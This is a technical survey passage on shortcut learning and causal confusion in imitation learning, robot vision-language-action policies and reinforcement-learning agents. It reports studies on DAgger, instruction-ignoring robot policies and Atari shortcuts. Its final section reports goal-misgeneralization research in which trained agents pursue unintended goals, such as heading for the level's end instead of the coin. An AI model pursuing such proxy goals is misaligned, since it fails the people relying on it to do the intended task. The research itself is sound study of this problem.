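DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, doesn't require the developer to guess which input the policy wrongly relies on. The developer lets the policy act, asks the expert for the right action in the situations the policy reaches, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. In the driving example, the new data include frames in which a pedestrian is ahead and the brake light is off because the policy failed to brake. The expert labels those frames "brake", which contradicts the shortcut.

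Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, state the standard guarantees for imitation with and without such queries. Let *J* be the expected total cost over *T* steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let ε be the policy's error rate. For plain imitation, also called behavioural cloning, and for DAgger, the bounds are

$$J_{\text{cloning}} \le J_{\text{expert}} + T^2\varepsilon, \qquad J_{\text{DAgger}} \le J_{\text{expert}} + u\,T\varepsilon$$

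where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The first bound grows with the square of *T* because an early mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and spoil all the remaining steps. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and *u* equal to 1, the extra cost is at most 10 for cloning and 0.1 for DAgger.

DAgger needs an expert who can answer while the policy is learning, and the policy may have to get into dangerous situations first. Dropout on the history avoids both problems. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale used it for a driving policy. During training, they randomly hid inputs that might reveal past actions, so the policy had to learn to manage without them some of the time. But the policy sees those inputs again when it drives, and can still rely on them.

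Wen and colleagues compared these methods on their simulated robots. The table gives the average reward on three of the six tasks.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from one frame | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Cloning from two frames | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Two frames, with dropout on the history | 223 | 283 | 406 |
| Mask search, 100 environment interactions | 145 | 474 | 714 |
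| DAgger, 100 queries | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

DAgger did best, and dropout did worse than plain cloning from two frames. The second frame helped on all three tasks, though only slightly on Hopper, so history can be useful despite the copycat problem, but the problem can limit how much the policy gains from it. Wen and colleagues' own remedy, which removes excess information about the previous action from the representation, is one of the methods for removing a named attribute.

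De Haan and colleagues found the opposite ranking of mask search and DAgger. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn rewards similar to the mask search's. The rankings probably differ because of the inputs. De Haan and colleagues supplied the previous action as a separate input, which a mask can hide. In Wen and colleagues' tasks, the policy had to infer the previous action from many joint positions, which it also needed for other purposes.

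### The covariate-shift dispute

Spencer and colleagues reject the causal diagnosis and attribute the failure to *covariate shift*, a change in how often each input occurs while the right answer to each input stays the same. The policy's mistakes affect its later observations, leading to inputs that were rare in the expert's data. In the recording above, a pedestrian is ahead while the brake light is off only on the first frame of each stop, which accounts for ten of the 10,000 frames. A policy that fails to brake encounters this combination much more often.

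They also argue that the example has no true confounder, because the policy observes everything that matters. The expert responds to a given combination of pedestrian and light in the same way whether it arose naturally or an experimenter arranged it. Plain cloning would therefore learn the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every combination and a model able to represent the expert. The test of switching on the light by hand is consistent with this, because it shows only that the light is misleading when considered apart from the rest of the observation.

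Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the model can represent the expert exactly, so more data is enough. In the hard regime, the model cannot represent the expert exactly and reaches situations the expert never visits, so someone has to ask the expert what to do there. In the "Goldilocks" regime between them, the model still cannot represent the expert exactly, but the expert visits every relevant situation at least occasionally.

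For this middle regime, they propose to run the policy in a simulator and give each expert example a weight of

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ(*s*) is how often each visits situation *s*. If a pedestrian with the light off makes up 0.1% of the expert's frames and 5% of the policy's, those frames get a weight of 50. If these ratios are bounded and the estimates are accurate, the extra cost grows in proportion to *T*, as it does with DAgger, without any new queries.

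Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning from 25 demonstrations came close to the expert on most of seven standard control tasks. On Hopper, for example, it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning to be weak, and report reasonable results with stronger optimization and different models. This supports the view that some published failures came from poor training. But good results on standard tasks do not show how well cloning works when an input is misleading, and Spencer and colleagues consider these benchmarks too easy to reproduce the failures seen in real robots.

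De Haan and colleagues' results partly fit both accounts. In some tasks, more demonstrations fixed the policies that saw the previous action, as Spencer and colleagues would predict. GAIL, which trains on situations that the policy itself produces, learned about equally well with and without the previous action. But covariate shift does not explain why the policy relied on the brake light rather than the pedestrian when both were visible. The earlier results on availability and rare exceptions help explain that reliance, and feedback explains why it harms performance so much.

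Both sides agree that more data cannot solve the problem if the expert saw something the policy cannot see. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats such hidden variables as a separate problem from causal confusion, in which the policy observes the nuisance features but does not know the causal structure. In its simulated recommendation task, imitation was optimal when the distribution of the hidden variable stayed the same and got worse as it shifted.

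*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a clearer example with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The expert has the robot's true heading, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The wind also pushes the robot, so the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns in a way that depends on the wind. After the wind changed, four standard imitation methods never reached the goal. Without the compass, the same methods succeeded in 74% to 91% of runs in the medium maze, compared with 88% for the expert.

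Three of the four standard methods had trained by acting in the maze, so they had experienced the consequences of their own actions. Their training rewards were nearly the same with and without the compass, because the wind had not yet changed. Feedback therefore cannot explain the whole failure. The remedy requires a causal diagram that identifies the compass as unsafe, which the researchers had because they built the simulation. Results for a humanoid robot were less clear: in the larger of two mazes, plain cloning succeeded in 5% of runs with the misleading sensor and 8% without it, while the expert succeeded in 7%.

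In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe another failure that they say no amount of data can remove. They leave a large robot model unchanged and train a small module to correct it whenever a human operator takes over. The module's target is the operator's action minus the large model's action. They prove that if the module also receives the large model's action as input, its task is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch.

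In a simulated thermal-pad placement task, the large model succeeded in 57.5% of trials. The correction module raised the success rate to 95.0%, but the rate was 40.0% when the module also received the large model's action. Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion. It differs from the brake-light case because the large model's action is part of the target and remains so in deployment.

### Gaze and markers

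A human demonstrator usually knows which objects matter, and recent methods try to record that knowledge along with the actions. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use an eye tracker. They turn the expert's gaze into a map *g* that is bright where the expert looked in the current frame and dimmer around points from nearby frames. They then train the policy with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{cloning}} + \frac{\lambda}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert \phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i \big\rVert^2$$

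Here ψ(*o*) is the output of the network's image encoder, and φ turns it into a map of the regions where the encoder is most active. *N* is the number of images, and *M* is the size of each map. The weight λ sets how strongly the network's map must match the expert's gaze. The policy needs no eye tracker after training.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded people playing 15 Atari games and printed the previous action on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done. Gaze training improved on behavioral cloning by an average of 27.1% in these altered games and 13.0% in the unaltered ones, which suggests that gaze helped the policy ignore the printed action. The best rival method that also added a gaze term to the loss improved on cloning by 12.8% in the altered games. But in DemonAttack, the printed action reduced the cloning score from 734 to 263, and gaze training raised it only to 437.

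In a driving simulator, gaze training improved the driving score by about 8% on both familiar and new routes, though the researchers trained only one model per method. Experts also sometimes look at irrelevant things. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method does not address copycat errors that arise over time. A driver's gaze may correctly direct the policy's attention to the car ahead, but the policy can still use two views of that car to infer its own previous action.

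In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the demonstrator attaches small markers to the relevant objects and describes the task aloud. Software finds the marked or mentioned objects in each image and blacks out everything else. A first network learns from these masked images to predict the marker positions and the demonstrated actions. A second network then learns to produce the first network's representation from the full images, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech when it works alone.

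In one simulated task, a robot arm learned to pick up a red block from the left or right side of a table. With 120 demonstrations, it also almost always picked up the block from the centre, where the competing methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. However, the researchers had also given their method images of the block in random positions, labelled with the position but not with actions. Those extra labels may account for at least some of its advantage in the centre.

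Dai and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on four kitchen tasks. During training for one task, a yellow cup always stood behind the button that the robot had to press, but during testing it did not. Their method had a higher success rate than two alternatives on all four tasks, with 10 to 20 demonstrations per task. Each task had only 9 to 40 test scenes. The method also depends on the demonstrator marking or mentioning everything that matters, because the first network cannot learn from an object that the mask has removed.

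## Robot policies that follow the scene and ignore the instruction

A general-purpose robot policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and outputs the robot's next movements. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, built by taking a network that has already learned to relate images to text and training it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations.

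Demonstrations are expensive, so developers pool datasets that different laboratories collected separately. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, has over a million recordings. Each laboratory used its own rooms and cameras and usually recorded only a few tasks. The scene therefore shows which dataset a recording came from, which narrows down the task. A policy can use the scene in place of the instruction, much as the pneumonia classifier used the hospital.

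Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, used a simulator to test three policies trained on this collection. The instruction was to put the spoon on the towel, a task from one of the pooled datasets. All three consistently reached for a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in another dataset.

The researchers then produced a similar failure on a real robot arm with π0, a widely used vision-language-action model. They fine-tuned it on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, seen from a left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag there, seen from a right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. When they switched the cameras, the policy tended to move the bag paired with that viewpoint in training, whatever the instruction. Guo and colleagues count such failures as a form of causal confusion and consider the problem unsolved.

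### Success without an instruction

A policy that ignores its instructions can still do well on a standard benchmark. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) deleted the instructions from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and measured how often three policies still succeeded.

| Policy | With instructions | Without instructions | Without instructions, same scene for every task |
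|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5, its successor | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

The last column covers the one group of tasks in which the scene gives no clue about what to do. In the other groups, the scene was often enough for a model to succeed without the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports an even smaller gap on 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, where a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and one trained with them 47.8%.

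Fang and colleagues also gave the policies new, feasible instructions in the familiar LIBERO scenes. π0.5 carried out the new task in 13.2% of trials but did the scene's original training task instead in 60.9%. Lack of skill explains only part of the failure. In one group of tasks, removing the object used in the training task raised the three policies' average success on the same new instructions from 20% to 40%.

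### Measuring diversity and fragmentation

Xing and colleagues trace the problem to two properties of the pooled data: each dataset has little variety, and the datasets barely overlap. To measure these, they used pretrained vision networks to turn the first image of each recording into a vector of length 1. The similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is e^(−*t*‖*a*−*b*‖²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A dataset's diversity is the inverse of the average similarity within it, and the disparity of *m* datasets is the inverse of the average similarity between them:

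$$S_{\text{diversity}}(D) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim D}\big[e^{-t\lVert a-b\rVert^2}\big]}, \qquad S_{\text{disparity}} = \frac{m(m-1)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D_i,\,b\sim D_j}\big[e^{-t\lVert a-b\rVert^2}\big]}$$

The researchers compared 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment with image collections such as ImageNet and found the robot datasets far less diverse. Even DROID, whose makers aimed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. But the exponential in the diversity measure exaggerates such gaps. With *t* = 20, a dataset whose vectors are all a squared distance of 0.1 apart has a diversity of 7.4, and one with squared distances of 0.5 has about 22,000.

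The result for disparity depends on the similarity threshold *t*. At low values, the robot datasets look more alike than the image collections, since most of them show indoor tabletops. At high values, where only near-identical images count as similar, they look more separate than the image collections, because hardly any scene appears in two datasets. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one dataset, but the wording of the instructions still differs less between datasets than the images do. This probably makes the scene the easier cue for a policy to pick up.

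### The formula for two datasets

Xing and colleagues' first proposition gives the strength of the resulting correlation for two datasets. Let *u* be the task and *v* a nuisance feature, such as the camera viewpoint. The proposition assumes that

1. each dataset supplies half of the pooled data,
2. the datasets have no tasks and no viewpoints in common, and
3. task and viewpoint are independent within each dataset.

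Identifying the task means identifying the dataset, which takes 1 bit, and then the task within that dataset. The same holds for the viewpoint, so

$$H(u) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(u_1)+H(u_2)\big], \qquad H(v) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(v_1)+H(v_2)\big]$$

The viewpoint reveals the dataset but, by the third assumption, nothing more about the task. The mutual information I(*u*;*v*) is therefore exactly 1 bit. Dividing it by the average of the two entropies gives the normalized mutual information:

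$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u;v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{2}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where *C* is the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, H(*u*₁) + H(*u*₂) + H(*v*₁) + H(*v*₂). The table works this out for equally common tasks and viewpoints.

| Tasks per dataset | Viewpoints per dataset | *C* | Normalized mutual information | Tasks guessed correctly from the viewpoint alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
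| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 100% |

In the first three rows, more variety makes the viewpoint less useful as a substitute for the instruction. The last row shows a weakness of the measure, because extra viewpoints halve the normalized value even though each dataset still has a single task, so the viewpoint still determines the task.

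The third assumption also fails for some real datasets. In one from Berkeley, human activity in the room changed the background at the same times as the task changed, so background and task were correlated within the dataset.

A second proposition gives an upper limit on the correlation when the datasets overlap. The limit is 0 if both contain the same tasks and viewpoints. Overlap does help, but the correlation can still be above 0 if the datasets contain those tasks and viewpoints in different proportions. For example, if task A and viewpoint A each make up 90% of one dataset and 10% of the other, with task B and viewpoint B making up the rest, the viewpoint matches the task 82% of the time in the pooled data, which is 0.32 bits of information.

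### Controlled tests

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on LIBERO tasks that differ in a bowl's starting position. They built two training sets, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles, then tested the policies on each set's positions with the other set's angles. People watched the videos and gave each trial a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly followed the viewpoint, 0 if it followed the instruction and 0.5 if they could not tell.

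Widening the range of angles in each set or moving the two ranges closer together reduced shortcut learning in all three policies tested. As the data improved, the policies went from relying entirely on the viewpoint, with no successes, to succeeding in some swapped trials. The effect of widening is hard to isolate, because widening the ranges around fixed centres also narrows the gap between them. More bowl positions helped the two policies that receive instructions but not the third, which receives only images.

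Variety can also do harm. One policy's success in swapped trials fell to zero when the number of viewpoints increased from two to ten, with each task given its own.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) repeated the viewpoint test with two tasks and more networks, and found that the choice of network matters for robot policies too. When the viewpoints differed most, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of swapped trials. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did so with the same data, but it completed the right task only 10% of the time. Giving SmolVLA the pretrained vision-language network from π0 made it the most shortcut-prone of the variants tested.

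On the real robot, Xing and colleagues tried two ways to connect the datasets. One added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints. The other used an image generator to show each existing demonstration from the opposite viewpoint.

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success with viewpoints swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate datasets | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
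| With generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

The success of adding a third object is surprising, because the demonstrations with it do not rule out the shortcut. A policy could fit all the training data by using the instruction to recognize the third task and the viewpoint to choose between the other two. Needing the instruction for one task apparently led the policy to use it for all three. The generated views do contradict the shortcut but worked less well, perhaps because the images were imperfect. With only ten trials per condition, the difference between the two remedies is uncertain.

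In a separate test, the researchers digitally swapped a banana and a watermelon between their original scenes. The shortcut score on the real robot fell from 0.8 to about 0.25. They have not tried this editing on a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment.

### More data or different data

In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) compared collecting more demonstrations with changing their content. They trained π0.5 to put a named object into a named container and tested it on 50 real layouts. In separate trials, they placed a distracting object near the robot's wrist camera or made the gripper close on nothing. In successful demonstrations, a lift always follows a grasp, so a policy can learn to lift without checking whether the gripper holds anything.

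The PerturBot method changes the training data in three ways. It inserts distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the robot's path, so that the recorded action remains correct. It adds detailed descriptions that specify, for example, which hand closes on which mug. It also adds recordings of random movements and failed attempts, relabeled with what the robot actually did.

| Training | Success | Reached for the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
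|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| 500 demonstrations, no wrist camera | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| PerturBot | 84% | 20% | 24% |

Doubling the demonstrations barely affected either shortcut. Removing the wrist camera prevented most of the reaches for the distractor, but only by removing information that the policy needed. PerturBot's gains depend on someone recording the random and failed movements and checking that every label matches the action. Relabelling also cannot teach the policy a recovery that is missing from the recordings.

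Generated video is another source of variety. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, used a model that changes a demonstration's background and lighting but preserves its motion. They scored each mixture of real and generated video by how accurately a policy trained on it predicted the recorded actions in familiar and altered scenes. The score was 0 by definition for real video alone, 56 with equal amounts, and 60 with twice as much generated as real video. It dropped to 37 with three times as much, then rose to 54 with four times.

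Training a policy on every mixture takes a lot of compute, so the researchers use the features of the data to choose a mixture before training. They project the features onto their direction of greatest variance, then divide the absolute value of the projections' mean by their standard deviation. A low ratio correctly predicted the drop in performance at three to one, but the ratio was also low at four to one, where the policy did well.

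On a real robot, the chosen mixture raised π0's success at picking up a toy from 40% to 70% in familiar scenes and from 5% to 85% with new backgrounds, in 20 trials each. The comparison policy was trained without generated video, so these trials show that adding the video helped but not that the choice of proportion mattered. Each π0 training run took about 400 GPU-hours.

### Making the instruction matter

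Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, leaves the data alone. During training, a small added classifier tries to identify the task from the visual features alone. The classifier minimizes its own loss *L*_task, while the visual part of the network minimizes

$$L_{\text{action}} - w\,L_{\text{task}}$$

so it learns to support good actions and to make the classifier fail. The weight *w* sets the balance. The visual features keep changing in response to the classifier, which makes them an unstable guide to the task, and the policy comes to rely on the instruction. The information does not disappear, since a new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the images.

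The table gives averages over three training runs in the viewpoint test, before and after scrubbing.

| Policy | Success, swapped | Wrong task attempted, swapped | Success, familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |

One of the three π0.5 runs still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. Scrubbing greatly improved SmolVLA even though SmolVLA had not been attempting the wrong task, so scrubbing must also help in some other way. On a real robot, where cup colour and background both indicated the task, scrubbing raised a SmolVLA variant's success rate in swapped trials from 0% to 100%. This test used one training run per condition.

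Scrubbing requires a task label for every demonstration, and all the tests involved only two tasks. The researchers also chose *w* partly by its results in swapped trials. A developer who does not know the shortcut could not run those trials. A simpler approach, penalizing attention to the images, left π0 attempting the wrong task in 68% of swapped trials.

Fang and colleagues correct the policy while it runs. Their method computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

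$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose the scene alone would move the arm 10 cm to the left and the instruction reduces this to 4 cm. With ω = 1.5, the arm moves 1 cm to the left. With ω = 3, it moves 8 cm to the right, which may overshoot the target. π0.5's success with new instructions in familiar scenes rose from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained model supplied the action without the instruction. Using the separate model nearly doubled memory use and increased the time per prediction from 80 to 133 milliseconds.

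### Masking the rest of the scene

The centre of the human retina, the fovea, sees fine detail while the surroundings stay blurred. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, imitate this with a small network that reads the instruction and marks the relevant parts of each image, such as the robot and the object it must move. During fine-tuning, an extra loss compares the policy's attention *α* with this mask *M*, after scaling each to sum to 1:

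$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda \left\lVert \frac{\alpha}{\sum_i \alpha_i} - \frac{M}{\sum_i M_i} \right\rVert^2$$

The method resembles training on a demonstrator's gaze, except that people mark the relevant regions in a separate set of recordings, and the small network generalizes from those examples. The policy runs without the masks after training.

π0.5's average success rate rose from 41% to 71% on eight simulated tasks with irrelevant objects added to the scene. On five real tasks with similar disturbances, it rose from 27% to 53%, and in undisturbed scenes it rose from 60% to 69%. The attention and action parts of the loss conflicted in over half of the 20,000 training steps. In those steps, the researchers removed the part of the attention update that opposed the action update, because training became unstable without this correction.

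These gains are large, but the tests added clutter without changing the instruction. The results show that the policies became harder to distract, which is useful in a kitchen or a factory. However, a policy could pass these tests by always carrying out the one task it had learned in that scene.

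## Agents trained by reward that follow the wrong cue

Unlike a policy trained on recordings, a policy trained by reward can break some correlations through its own actions. A car that braked only when its brake light was on would hit a pedestrian and receive a low reward, so training would move it away from that rule.

An agent can't break a correlation through its own actions if the environment fixes that correlation. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that trains where traffic is heavy by day and light at night. Brightness depends on the sun and traffic depends on people's habits, and the car can't change either. If it learns to judge traffic by brightness, it may fail when a special event makes traffic heavy at night.

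Agents can also create correlations through their own behavior, which *Bad Habits* (2023) calls policy confounding. Suppose a sign at the entrance to a maze shows which of two exits has the reward. An agent that always keeps left after one sign and right after the other can forget the sign, because its position reveals what the sign showed. If it slips on ice and ends up on the other side, it will head for the wrong exit. *Breaking Habits* (2025) contrasts this with research on imitation, which focuses on correlations that the agent did not help create. Exploration would expose such a habit, but a trained agent seldom leaves its usual path.

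### Scenery that marks progress

In a benchmark based on the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, the agent earns reward for moving right. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 47 levels and tested them on 11 new ones. Heatmaps highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds. Both correlate with progress because the clock runs and the background scrolls backwards as the character advances.

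Two further experiments give better evidence than the heatmaps. In the first, a policy that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the target training reward of 5,000. In the second, covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The gain is modest, but the clouds were still visible.

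Song and colleagues also built a simple model of the problem. The game has a hidden state *s*, and the best action is *Ps*, where *P* is a fixed matrix. The agent observes the state twice, once through a matrix *W*꜀ that is the same in every level and once through a matrix *W*θ that changes with the level, like scenery:

$$o = \begin{pmatrix} W_c\,s \\ W_\theta\,s \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_\alpha = \big(\alpha P W_c^{\top},\ \ (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^{\top}\big)$$

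Multiplying either half of the observation by its own transposed matrix recovers *s*. The policy *K*_α therefore outputs α*Ps* + (1 − α)*Ps* = *Ps*, which is the best action whatever the value of α. When the scenery changes, only the policy with α = 1 still outputs the best action. With a single training level, the solution with the smallest weights has α = ½, so half of each action comes from the scenery. With *n* levels whose scenery is unrelated, that share falls to 1/(*n* + 1), or a tenth with nine levels.

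In a one-step version of the task, gradient descent provably can't remove the scenery component. In experiments on the full task, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of scenery dimensions. Adding or widening linear layers narrowed the gap, although neither change let the policy represent anything new. Enlarging a network had the opposite effect on the rarest groups in Waterbirds, so the effect of size on shortcuts varies.

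### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

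The researchers then varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Random placement in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents failed, meaning that they missed the coin and reached the end, and larger shares reduced it further. An agent that ignored the coin would still hit it by accident in some levels, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even the agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin in training failed less often than that.

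Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. They found that hiding the coin barely changed the original agent's reward, so it must have collected most coins by accident. Spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make agents collect coins anywhere.

Making 2% of the levels exceptions helped CoinRun agents a lot, while 5% of exceptions in Waterbirds did not stop classifiers from relying on the background. One likely reason is that CoinRun can generate a practically unlimited number of levels, so an agent can't memorize the exceptions the way a classifier can memorize 240 images.

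Small variations in training are not always enough. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. It still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

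### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The correlation in CoinRun was deliberate, but a similar one went unnoticed for years in Pong, one of the most common test games in reinforcement learning. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

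Researchers discovered the shortcut by training an agent whose decisions they could read as a decision tree. The tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it in play, both this agent and ordinary deep networks did no better than random play. Heatmaps had not revealed the shortcut, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. The readable agent's concept bottleneck allowed the researchers to remove the opponent from its inputs, which fixed the problem.

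In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) point out that giving an agent a list of objects instead of pixels does not remove the correlation. Their own tool, which infers a game's rules from recordings, made a similar mistake. It concluded that the opponent's paddle moves at the speed of the ball. This rule is simpler than the real one and usually gives the same answer. As one fix, they suggest altering the ball's speed and checking whether this directly changes the paddle's movement.

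### Failing at easier games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked mainly at changes that make Atari games easier or leave the difficulty about the same, because people, like agents, often fail when a game becomes harder. Their tool, HackAtari, makes these changes by editing the game's memory while it runs. The table gives scores before and after some of the changes for agents trained with three common algorithms.

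| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all blocks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

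About 130 people also played, each learning one of 15 games and then trying a changed version. They did better on the changed version in 13 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms did worse still. The comparison somewhat favours the people because they always played the changed version last, after more practice. This advantage is unlikely to explain why most agents can no longer cross a road once the cars have stopped.

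Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The Pong result supports this well, because the change isolates a known cue. IMPALA's score barely changed, however, so the shortcut is not inevitable. In Boxing, the agent may not recognize its own boxer in a new colour. Kangaroo is the least convincing case. Delfosse and colleagues had found that punching monkeys in the original game earns more than climbing to rescue the baby kangaroo, the game's official aim. Removing the monkeys therefore removes the source of points the agent had learned to use, and the fault lies at least partly in the reward.

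Agents that received objects instead of pixels as input coped well with colour changes but still did much worse after most changes to the gameplay. Each agent had learned a single game from scratch, so these results are weak evidence about large pretrained models.

### Did the agent miss the coin or learn the wrong goal?

An agent may run past the coin for one of two reasons. Its network may never have learned to distinguish the coin from the scenery, as a classifier might never learn to recognize a cow. Or the network may represent the coin well while the policy steers the agent toward something else. Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Three tests could help distinguish the two explanations.

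| Test | If the network does not represent the coin | If it does, but the policy heads elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the coin | No change | Little or no change |
| Predict the coin's position from the representation | Fails | Succeeds |
| Retrain briefly with coins in new places | Slow improvement | Fast improvement |

Hiding the coin had almost no effect, which fits both explanations. The experiment with 2% random coins leaves the last question open, because those agents trained with the random coins from the start and may have learned a different representation.

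Langosco and colleagues examined what the agent was heading for instead. Their training algorithm uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to give high estimates at the wall, so it is hard to attribute a single goal to the agent.

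The maze is better evidence that an agent learned a wrong goal. An agent that only moved up and right would get stuck in dead ends, so reaching the corner of an unfamiliar maze requires navigation. In a second maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, which it could identify in training by either colour or shape. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to look for the colour.

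Shah, Varma and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than a random policy. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have used them to detect the mistake.

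The two papers define goal misgeneralization differently. Langosco and colleagues ask which of two hypotheses better explains the agent's path τ: that it is pursuing some reward function *R*, or that it is mechanically following some policy *d*:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or policy. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the test reward is low and *p*_agt is greater than *p*_dev on average. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that returned to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and a probability of 0.07 for one that got stuck after starting in a new place. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, according to the paper.

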